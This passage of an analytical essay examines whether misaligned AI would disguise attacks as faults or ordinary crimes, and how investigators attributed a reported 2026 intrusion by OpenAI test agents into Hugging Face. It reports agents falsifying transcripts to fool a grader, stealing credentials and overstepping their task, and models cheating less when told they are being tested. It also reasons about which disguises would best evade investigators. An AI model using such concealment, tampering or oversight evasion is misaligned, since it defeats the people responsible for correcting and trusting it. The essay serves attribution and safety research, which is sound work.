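Its first two premises most directly support avoiding detection. If discovery is the danger, an AI should prefer an intrusion that nobody investigates to one that investigators explain wrongly. This kind of concealment involves no ordinary explanation, and it is not always possible, because some aims have visible effects. If an AI steals money, for instance, the owner will eventually notice.

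When an AI can't avoid visible effects, the best disguise depends on what those effects are. Sabotage is best disguised as a fault, because software fails constantly and most organisations repair it without looking for a suspect. The makers of fast16 seem to have relied on this when they introduced small errors into engineering calculations. But if the fault occurs in a system that the AI operates, engineers will suspect the AI of making a mistake and may retrain or replace it. The disguise is safer in a system that the AI is not supposed to have touched.

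Posing as unnamed criminals suits theft, because the AI wouldn't need to fake a motive or invent a history. There are also so many real thieves that police can't pursue them all. The third premise is therefore probably strongest for theft.

The argument is weakest for framing a particular state, which requires planting the most evidence, creates an opponent who knows the accusation is false, and might start a conflict that harms the AI. Framing a state might still make sense for an AI that wanted two countries to fight, or for one that expected a thorough investigation whatever it did and wanted to delay it by a few days.

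The arguments support a narrower conclusion than the premises first suggested. A capable misaligned AI that people could still stop would probably try to avoid notice, and if it could not, it would have good reason to resemble a fault or an ordinary crime. The arguments also suggest that the value of 0.5 in the invented case, which was a guess about planting one particular group's mark, was too high.

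### Does the hypothesis explain everything?

A critic may object that no evidence could count against the hypothesis that an AI is hiding this well, because a believer can explain ordinary evidence as part of the disguise and odd evidence as the AI's mistake. Heuer saw this problem in deception hypotheses generally.

In 2015, the philosopher John Danaher made a similar complaint about the treacherous turn. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares it to an argument in the debate about God. Atheists point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so people's failure to see a purpose is not evidence that there is none. In a summary for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, Danaher writes that both arguments have significant "epistemic costs" for the people who make them.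 In the case of the treacherous turn, good behaviour stops being evidence of safety, and it becomes hard to say what would count as evidence.

Danaher limits the problem to what people can infer about AI systems. In cyberattack attribution, it would also affect what they can infer about human attackers, because if an AI can imitate criminals, there is some doubt about every case against a criminal.

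Arithmetic answers part of the objection. Suppose that when criminals carry out an attack, the evidence looks criminal 95 percent of the time. As with group L's mark, even perfect imitation changes the odds little. Finding such evidence can multiply the odds of an AI against criminals by at most 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. Odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 1 to 950. Even ten such clues would raise them only to about 1 to 600, if criminals leave each clue 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. Someone who thinks an AI is behind an ordinary-looking robbery must therefore have been mostly convinced before seeing the evidence.

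The next table shows what happens if the AI's disguise is less reliable. "Other evidence" means anything that doesn't look criminal.

| How often the AI's attacks look criminal | Effect of criminal-looking evidence on the odds of an AI | Effect of other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 1.05 | × 0 |
| 97% | × 1.02 | × 0.6 |
| 80% | × 0.84 | × 4 |
| 50% | × 0.53 | × 10 |

No row has both numbers above 1. If the AI would leave ordinary evidence more often than real criminals do, strange evidence counts against the AI hypothesis, while ordinary evidence counts against it if the AI often slips. Someone who treats both kinds of evidence as support is using a different row for each. If they state in advance how well the AI hides, evidence can count against their hypothesis.

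If the disguise is very good, though, ordinary evidence multiplies the odds that such an AI exists by a number so close to 1 that investigators learn almost nothing, for or against. The objection is right that they could examine a thousand robberies without finding out whether the AI exists.

### Testing the hypothesis before a disaster

Researchers can also test the hypothesis without waiting for an attack, because it is a claim about how capable models behave when they have something to hide. If it is right, models that can gain from misconduct should misbehave more when they think nobody will check. In mock intrusions, agents with a reason to fear an investigation should tamper with evidence more often than agents without one, even if nobody tells them to. They should also adapt their cover to what they know about the investigators. For example, an agent that reads that the security team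 suspects a faulty update should make its damage look like the result of one. More capable models should do all this better. Models have already falsified records of their own actions, which provides some evidence on the simplest of these predictions.

Karnofsky suggests that researchers could run such tests by putting an AI in a closed environment where misconduct is rewarded, letting it succeed, and not training it to stop. An AI that only cares about its current score would then have no reason to hold back. The method might fail on a deceptively aligned AI, which has longer-term aims and could recognise the opportunity as a test and decline it. Researchers might still learn something by training that AI to do work that would hurt its own plans, such as finding security flaws that its developers could then fix. The AI might resist even this training, which is known as gradient hacking.

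The hypothesis is therefore easiest to test on the AIs that have the least reason to deceive an investigator. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if capable models repeatedly passed up disguises that would have worked, in situations they had strong reason to think were real. Someone who believes the hypothesis could still reply that the models knew they were being tested. Researchers can guard against this by agreeing beforehand how to check whether a model recognised the test, and what result would lower their estimate of the hypothesis's probability.

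### If the AI knows the prediction

AI models learn from published text, so a capable one may have learned of the prediction that a misaligned AI would hide behind an ordinary explanation. That could make the prediction useless, depending on how specific it is.

A misaligned AI that knows it is expected to avoid discovery still has no reason to confess. Burglars know that police expect them to wear gloves, and they wear gloves anyway because leaving fingerprints would be worse. The prediction also helps the police, who know not to clear a suspect merely because there are no prints. Similarly, investigators who expect a misaligned AI to hide know not to rule one out merely because they find no sign of it.

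Predictions about which disguise an AI would choose are less reliable. If investigators searched every robbery for signs of an AI but ignored software faults, an AI could make its actions look like software faults instead. Bostrom wrote that it would be "hubristic" to think people could anticipate all the strategies of a very advanced AI, which is a reason to doubt any forecast of the disguise it would use.

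Investigators can still gain by choosing at random what to examine, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI can disguise an attack as a crime or as a fault, and investigators have time to examine only one kind of incident closely. Close examination exposes the AI in 60 percent of fake crimes and 30 percent of fake faults. If investigators always examine apparent crimes, the AI will always fake faults and they will never catch it. If they instead examine apparent crimes a third of the time and apparent faults two-thirds of the time, at random, they will catch it in 20 percent of attacks whichever disguise it uses (0.6 × 1/3 and 0.3 × 2/3 both equal 0.2). The AI can't do better even if it knows this plan, because it can't know which kind of incident they will pick.

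A disguise also limits what the AI can do, which can help investigators. If the AI knows that excessive thoroughness and unusual skill attract attention, it must do less than it could and use cruder tools. An AI posing as a small gang can't steal as much as a large gang would without raising suspicion. It may accept these limits for a while, but its attacks will then do less damage.

If people come to believe that misaligned AIs carry out attacks and hide behind others, human attackers could exploit that belief. For example, a government could carry out an attack with its own AI agents and claim that it had lost control of them. Investigators would then have to consider a false flag in which people pose as a misaligned AI.

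## What AI agents have done to the evidence of their own actions

In 2026 researchers documented AI agents that falsified records of their own work without being told to. Most were cheating on tests and trying to fool the grading program. None of the researchers reported an agent that planted evidence to frame an outsider.

### Falsified records at OpenAI

The best evidence comes from the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI afterwards let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written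 reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

OpenAI gave the agents a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave each other messages. Many had impossible tasks, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything.

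The agents hesitated to hand these flags in. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag by cheating. So they looked for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. They wanted to stage a convincing break-in for the record and remove the evidence that they had already seen the flag. At least 20 percent of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. An earlier estimate was about half, but it used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering with the grader.

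Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, in which an agent had made the record differ from what happened. All of these falsifications were small tests and easy to spot, and the investigators found no agent that had used them to stage a whole break-in. The agents also tried to change existing entries, apparently without success. Some deleted the log files they could reach, even though they realised that the grader probably relied on a different copy.

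OpenAI's version of the grader didn't read transcripts, so the agents could have handed in the flags and passed. But they believed it did, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the grader worked. Their efforts to hide the cheating left far more evidence of misconduct than the cheating itself would have.

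The agents did not try to falsify their written reasoning, although a grader with the full transcripts could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why. The forgers of Olympic Destroyer made a similar mistake when they copied a header but left startup code that contradicted it. In both cases, the forgers falsified the evidence they expected someone to check, and investigators learned the truth from what they had left unaltered.

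This behaviour fits two predictions of the hypothesis that a misaligned AI would hide. The agents tampered with evidence without being told to, and they based their cover on what they had read about the grader. But this is not a proper test of either prediction, because there was no comparison group of agents who thought nobody would read their transcripts.

### How far to trust the investigation

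Wijk and colleagues' first search for deception missed the successful falsifications, and they learned of them only on their third visit. On the earlier visits they had at most 285 transcripts, which contained a minority of the attack-related activity. OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third visit. To check how complete it was, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and were able to trace nearly all of them to the agents that wrote them.

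The 7 percent is probably too low. The search missed at least one falsification that the researchers knew about, and a good enough one might leave no trace. The researchers doubt that there were many of these undetectable falsifications, because they would have expected to also see some attempts of middling quality, between the crude tests and a perfect forgery.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless label, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues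 saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI could also remove anything that was not already public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about the text.

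Wijk and colleagues found that no agent rewrote old entries, but they investigated events only up to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had broken further into the company's systems by 19 July, which could have given them new ways to alter records.

### METR's list of 44 incidents

Other agents had hidden evidence of their actions before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR's accompanying list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions.

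In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. The July agents went a little further, since they could falsify new entries as the system recorded them.

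The list does not show how common such behaviour is. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from a larger number (it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating). It found another 24 in public documents, 21 of them in Anthropic's system cards (a developer's reports on a model's abilities and risks) and three in an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied two more cases anonymously. Anthropic may account for most of the public cases only because it published more. METR left out tests that researchers had designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it used a Claude model to grade how serious each case was.

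Worse incidents may be missing because companies did not notice or did not report them. The four companies could also redact non-public information about themselves or withdraw from the study without public notice. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

METR also considered whether agents could hide a rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small one but could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation by the company. The agents were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent than at engineering, but METR expected them to improve within months.

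A METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring software by acting as a misbehaving AI with access to the company's internal systems. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI that plans in writing leaves such notes, so METR thought the monitors would be very hard for current models to disable or fool.

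### Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut

Much of this evidence exists only because models write down what they are doing. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that one model could catch another cheating by reading its reasoning. This could be far more effective than looking only at the other model's actions and outputs, and it worked even when the weaker model did the reading.

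Developers can accidentally damage this evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent during training, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, shortcuts were mentioned about as often as before, so applying the penalty to the reasoning probably caused the change.

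Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much evidence Google lost. Suppose for simplicity that a model working honestly never mentions a shortcut. At the start of the run, finding no mention of one multiplied the odds that the model had worked honestly by about 9 (1 / 0.112). By the end, it was still evidence of honest work, but it multiplied the odds by less than 3.

The penalty discouraged certain words, and the model may have stopped using them without intending to hide what it did. Intent is also unclear when models misreport their work. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studied the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that the reasoning before a false report often contains no plan to deceive. Typically the model just writes that it will summarise what it has done. The false report might come from an intention to deceive or from a habit of making work sound complete.

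Findings on individual models are mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model in 13 of METR's cases. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* (akulakov) recounts that Anthropic's tools for interpreting the model's internal activity detected thoughts about what a grader would check, none of which appeared in its written reasoning. But *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the same model, records no clear case of deception unrelated to the task at hand and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

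### Deceiving a grader and deceiving a person

When the July agents' reasoning included a motive for altering a transcript, the target was always the automated grader. The agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step. Wijk and colleagues found that reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak. The clearest examples were the harmless labels on malicious submissions, and an agent that chose one stolen account over another because it looked better established and a request from it was more likely to be approved. OpenAI was running its own search for severe deception and had found nothing notable by the time the investigators spoke to its staff.

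An agent that can fool a grader may not be able to fool an investigator. A grader applies the same check every time, and an agent can study that check in advance. Investigators can change their questions, compare the record with a copy kept elsewhere, or ask another company for its logs. The July agents misjudged even the grader, which was much easier to predict than an investigator.

A model's false statements have also misled a human examiner, who for a time accepted a mundane explanation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a few days of tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model hardly ever seemed to cheat, and when automated graders did flag it for cheating, its account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first thought the graders had bugs. A careful look was enough to show that the model had misstated numbers in its code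 in ways that mattered. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to cast suspicion on the graders.

In one of peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the prompt also stated that the test was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the same sentence barely changed its predecessor's cheating rate, which fell from 57 to 53 percent. If a misaligned AI would hide, capable models should behave better when they think someone is checking. This result fits that expectation, but it is tentative, and the model may simply have taken the sentence as a hint about what the testers wanted.

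The result also makes reports of better behaviour harder to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. These models may be more honest, or they may be better at recognising a test.

### Has an agent framed anyone?

The agents in these cases passed wrongdoing off as normal work. They presented a flag they had worked out as one they had captured, or an unfinished task as finished. This is a simple way of hiding behind a mundane explanation, because anyone who believes the record sees an AI doing its job. None of these studies describes an agent that tried to frame someone else.

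In the closest case in the July records, one agent told the others on 13 July that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and that somebody had acted on the message. Another agent worried that an impostor could do the same on purpose, since anyone could post under any name. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages so that readers could check who had sent them. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and together had signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

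The stolen accounts could have thrown suspicion on their owners, but the agents seem to have used them only to get in. Agents have come closer to planting evidence in simulations. Anthropic describes experiments in which agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and stresses that these were not real incidents.

These cases don't prove that agents don't frame people, and they can't show how often a misaligned AI would plant evidence pointing to a given group. The agents were graded on whether they solved their tasks properly, and blaming someone else would not have raised their scores. An AI that expected investigators to search for a culprit would have a reason to frame someone that these agents lacked.

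### Short-term cheating and long-term aims

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. Almost everything in the July transcripts concerned passing a test within a few days. This resembles the mildest possibility Karnofsky described, an AI whose only goal is to score well on its current task.

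The July agents do not fully fit that description, because many of them worked for each other's scores as well as their own. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own run, and others pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain this behavior, but they did not investigate it. The agents shared an aim that went beyond any single task, although that aim was still to pass a test.

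The agents' motive was hard to establish, even with their reasoning available. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, repeated OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled about 60 percent as mainly wanting to understand the grader and about 30 percent as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records, but the investigators had no time to check these labels closely.

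Investigators of human conspiracies can hope that a participant will talk. The July agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from parts of it. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that went on to do so.

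## Finding evidence the intruder could not plant: the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had the transcripts that explain the July agents' behaviour, and Hugging Face could not see them. Hugging Face had thousands of records of the break-in but did not know whose agents had carried it out. It found out a week after the attack ended, when the two companies compared evidence they had collected separately.

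### What the victim knew

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from. It knew that the intruder had uploaded a malicious dataset, which made Hugging Face's servers run the intruder's code. The intruder had then stolen credentials (passwords and access keys) and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend.

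Hugging Face knew much less about who was responsible. The agents seemed to run on software made for security research, but the company couldn't tell which AI model they used. It said the model might be a commercial one whose safety limits someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable one with no such limits. The company reported the incident to law enforcement.

Both suggestions concern the model, but they also imply an attacker who wanted to break in. Hugging Face did not mention the possibility that an AI developer had lost control of its own models while testing them. Press coverage did not name a culprit either. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the incident as part of a shift from hackers who use AI to AI-led operations.

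The guess about security-research software was close, since the agents came from a security test. But criminals can use the same kind of software, so the clue did not point to OpenAI.

### What OpenAI had already seen

By then OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble for weeks. According to its technical report on the incident, the company's agents worked on isolated computers but could fetch software from an internal server running a product called Artifactory. In May some agents began leaving notes for each other on that server. On 26 May agents used the server to reach the internet, and at about the same time an internal team noticed an agent using the notes and getting online without permission.

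On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries to connect to many computers to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it went down. The next day responders found an unauthorised administrator account and add-ons that could run commands. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, set up a replacement and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

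OpenAI's staff therefore knew which machines and agents were involved. They treated the first episode as a test that had become hard to control and the second as a server that needed repair. Both descriptions were accurate but left out the larger problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster reaction.

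The agents really were taking a test and the server had crashed, so these ordinary readings did not require them to deceive anyone. If investigators explain an AI's misconduct as a routine fault, that alone is therefore not evidence that the AI arranged the explanation.

Hugging Face had missed warnings too. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's longer report of 27 July, several security systems detected the attack while it was under way, but the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody put them together in time.

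### How the two investigations met

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference. The staff who made contact evidently did not suspect that their own company was responsible.

Two days later OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's access rights. They came from agents that were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. At first nobody connected the two incidents. But the responders also discovered that agents in an earlier test had stored files in someone's account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They preserved the files and on 20 July found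 Hugging Face credentials among them.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems. It added that its investigation had turned up the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI publicly admitted its models' involvement the next day.

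The credentials were the weakest of these three links. Hugging Face had begun replacing credentials as a precaution, including some that the intruder might not have taken. If it had replaced half of them by then, a credential stolen in an unrelated break-in would have had an even chance of being among those replaced. Finding that a stolen credential had been replaced could then at most double the odds that the two incidents were the same. The agents had also found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them. OpenAI concluded from the credentials only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

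The server's name was more specific, but someone who wanted to frame OpenAI could have typed it into a file for Hugging Face to find. The name may also have leaked by accident. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the agents searched code websites and Hugging Face itself for machine names they had seen in their own surroundings. OpenAI's report does not explain when Hugging Face noticed the server's name, or why it had not led to OpenAI sooner.

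The shared account was the best evidence of the three. OpenAI found it by tracing damage to its own server, and Hugging Face found it while investigating a break-in elsewhere. The password had leaked online, so an unrelated hacker could also have used the account. But it would still be a remarkable coincidence if two separate intruders had used it in the same week, one against each company.

Together, the clues are much harder to explain as a forgery. A forger would have had to plant OpenAI's server name where Hugging Face would find it, and Hugging Face's credentials where a search inside OpenAI would find them. Someone who had broken into both companies could conceivably have done that, but they would also have had to fabricate the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues later examined more than a thousand transcripts of these.

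### Who held which evidence

No single company had the whole story. The main evidence was spread out as follows.

| Where the evidence was | What it contained | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs of its servers, a list of replaced credentials | How the intruder got in and what it reached |
| An outside computer the agents had taken over | The agents' commands | What they did, step by step |
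| The Organization 1 account | Tools, stolen credentials and other files | A connection between the two companies |
| OpenAI | Test instructions, transcripts, messages, server records | Which models acted, and what people had asked them to do |
| Public Hugging Face repositories | Tools and stolen files | How the agents worked |

The outside computer ran a code-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as saying it recovered the agents' logs from this machine while stopping the attack. The logs helped the company reconstruct about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July.

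The agents had full control of that machine, so in principle they could have changed its logs. Hugging Face could check those logs against its own records, which were safer but not fully secure, because the agents had also gained administrator rights on some of its servers. A forger would have had to make both sets agree. Hugging Face also had records of network traffic, which, noze reports, ruled out large-scale copying from an internal database that the agents had read.

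The companies' first public accounts appeared to conflict. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report describes a single attack that used all of these, in which the agents combined exposed user credentials with flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets.

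If Hugging Face had kept no logs, OpenAI would probably still have found the stolen credentials on 20 July. Hugging Face might then have learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, whose transcripts would have been enough to show who was responsible. But Hugging Face would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agents had taken.

If OpenAI had kept no logs, the culprit would have been much harder to identify. Hugging Face might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI through the server name, but OpenAI could not have told whether the attack came from its test, a rogue employee or an outsider using its computers. The case might well have stayed unsolved and been blamed on unknown criminals with an AI agent.

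Outside researchers later showed that the tools alone reveal little. The security firm HiddenLayer found two public repositories that the agents had used for storage. *Dead Drops in Public* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes recovering 510 files that the agents had uploaded in less than nine hours. Some of the agents' code used careful encryption, while one password-stealing program was eight lines long with hardly any error handling. A human team's best work usually indicates its skill, but HiddenLayer thought this did not hold here. It also acknowledged that the files could not establish a motive or prove their origin.

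The match also depended on luck. OpenAI began investigating after an alert about agents that were still breaking into its systems on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. If later agents had not broken in, OpenAI might have had all the evidence it needed without knowing to look for it.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze its evidence with commercial AI models, but they refused much of the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers. The Record questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without this analysis. OpenAI's alert came from its own systems, so OpenAI would probably have found the credentials anyway. But Hugging Face could confirm the connection quickly because it knew what its own evidence contained.

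### What was the "decoy activity"?

Hugging Face said in its first statement that its analysis helped to "separate genuine impact from decoy activity". A decoy is normally meant to mislead, so the phrase could suggest that the agents had tried to mislead investigators. Hugging Face used the phrase once in the statement and gave no example.

The company more likely meant the enormous number of failed attempts. Its later report, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes the successful route as hidden in the noise of thousands of failed ones. An agent that tries everything will bury its useful actions among useless ones without planning to.

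HiddenLayer found that the agents wasted a lot of effort in the part of the attack it studied. They wrote the same login procedure at least three times. They used one exploit on six copies of a program within six minutes and got identical results, and they guessed file names when they could have listed the folder. HiddenLayer suggested several possible causes, including short memories and many agents working in parallel, but did not describe any of this as a diversion. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents had tried to thwart human reviewers, although they did try to falsify transcripts to fool a grader.

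The agents encrypted the secrets they stole and disguised stored data with a code of their own. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered by working out the key. These measures were concealment, not a false flag. The agents were also keeping stolen passwords in public repositories, which would be a reason to encrypt them even without fear of an investigation. They left many status messages readable, which suggests that they were not following a consistent plan to stay hidden.

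### Attacks that people ran with AI

Other recent attacks also relied heavily on AI agents but were ordered by people. Anthropic detected one of these, an espionage campaign, in September 2025. It disclosed the campaign that November and attributed it to a Chinese state group it calls GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for most of the work.

Anthropic had evidence that Hugging Face lacked. As the model's provider, it could connect activity against many targets, while each victim could see at most the part that concerned it. An unusual pattern of requests can therefore reveal a campaign even if no victim notices anything. Account records can show who signed up and what they asked for, but linking those people to a government takes further evidence.

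The scale of an attack has become a misleading clue to who carried it out. The wiki entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a single operator who used two AI platforms to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks, a campaign that would previously have required a team. The security firm Gambit Security uncovered the details by recovering the attacker's materials, and nobody has attributed the operation to a state.

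The closest comparison with the Hugging Face intrusion is a campaign that Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described on 30 July 2026. According to UT Austin RSOC's summary, *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai sent one instruction over Telegram to an AI agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent then searched for vulnerable software, gave up on one product when it found few targets worth attacking, compared others by how widely they were used, and chose a new one.

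The hacker and the agent tried to attack more than 460 targets. None of the agent's own attempts succeeded, and the hacker broke into the three confirmed victims by hand. Unit 42 could follow the operation because the agent had mistakenly started a file server in its own home folder, which exposed the operation to anyone who found the server. The log of the agent's work included the human instruction that had started the operation.

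### Acting alone or under orders

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and the hacker's agent in Zhuhai both chose targets that nobody had named. The hacker wanted break-ins and let the agent decide where, while OpenAI wanted its agents to solve problems in a closed environment. The two cases could still have looked much the same to a victim watching its own network, so how independently an agent acts is a poor guide to whether it was acting under orders.

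The best evidence on this question is usually the instructions the agent received. Finding an order to attack would largely settle the matter. If investigators find no order, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed. If they would miss a real order one time in five, finding none would multiply the odds that the agent acted without one by 5 (1 / 0.2). If they have no access to the agent's instructions, they would miss every order, so finding none would leave the odds unchanged.

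OpenAI could supply the agents' instructions, and outside investigators read the agents' reasoning, in which they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. This is strong evidence that nobody had ordered the attack. In an ordinary investigation, the victim doesn't have the attacker's instructions or reasoning.

What an intruder takes can also be a clue to who it is. According to Hugging Face's later report, as Schneier quotes it, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. One of the tools HiddenLayer recovered searched the servers for the names of the test and the group behind its grading service. An agent taking the test had an obvious reason to want this material.

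The victim had this clue, and it would have been fairly hard to fake because it came from the purpose of the attack. But it did not settle the question, because a criminal might also want worked examples of how to break into software, and a dishonest AI company might want the answers to raise its model's score. HiddenLayer found that the agents' toolkit went well beyond what they needed for cheating. It included tools for listing everything in a cloud account and reading stored copies of hard drives, and nothing in the files distinguished it from the toolkit of an attacker with wider aims.

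A misaligned AI with secret aims would be even harder to recognise. Its instructions might be innocent, as they were in OpenAI's tests, and it might steal money or computing power, which human thieves also want. Investigators would then need to see its reasoning, or find records showing where the proceeds went and that no person controlled them.

### Where provider-side records fail

Records held by the provider are most useful when the provider runs the model and the intruder can't change them. Neither condition always applies.

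Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer seeing the instructions it is given. This let Hugging Face use GLM-5.2 for its investigation without the stolen credentials and attack data leaving its own computers. An attacker can keep its activities private in the same way. The Zhuhai hacker had also set up Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but used neither for the attacks. UT Austin RSOC reports that OpenAI's safeguards blocked some of the requests and that the company eventually disabled an account linked to the hacker. OpenAI could therefore learn from its records that someone had tried to misuse its model, but not what the agent running on DeepSeek's model had done.

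An AI that had copied itself to other computers would create a similar gap. Its developer might have a record of the copying but nothing about what the copy did next. Cloud companies would still have billing records and traffic logs if the copy rented or hijacked their machines. Investigators might have to work out which companies to ask, then gather small pieces of evidence from many of them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that even in the July incident, the agents had broken into accounts at four outside services.

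An AI might also alter the provider's logs. OpenAI saw no case in which its agents' tampering changed the logs that its graders or monitors used. But on 19 July, between the first alert and when responders began stopping the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, though an agent that wanted to hide might have tried to. The provider should therefore keep a copy of the logs that neither the agent nor any system it can break into can access.

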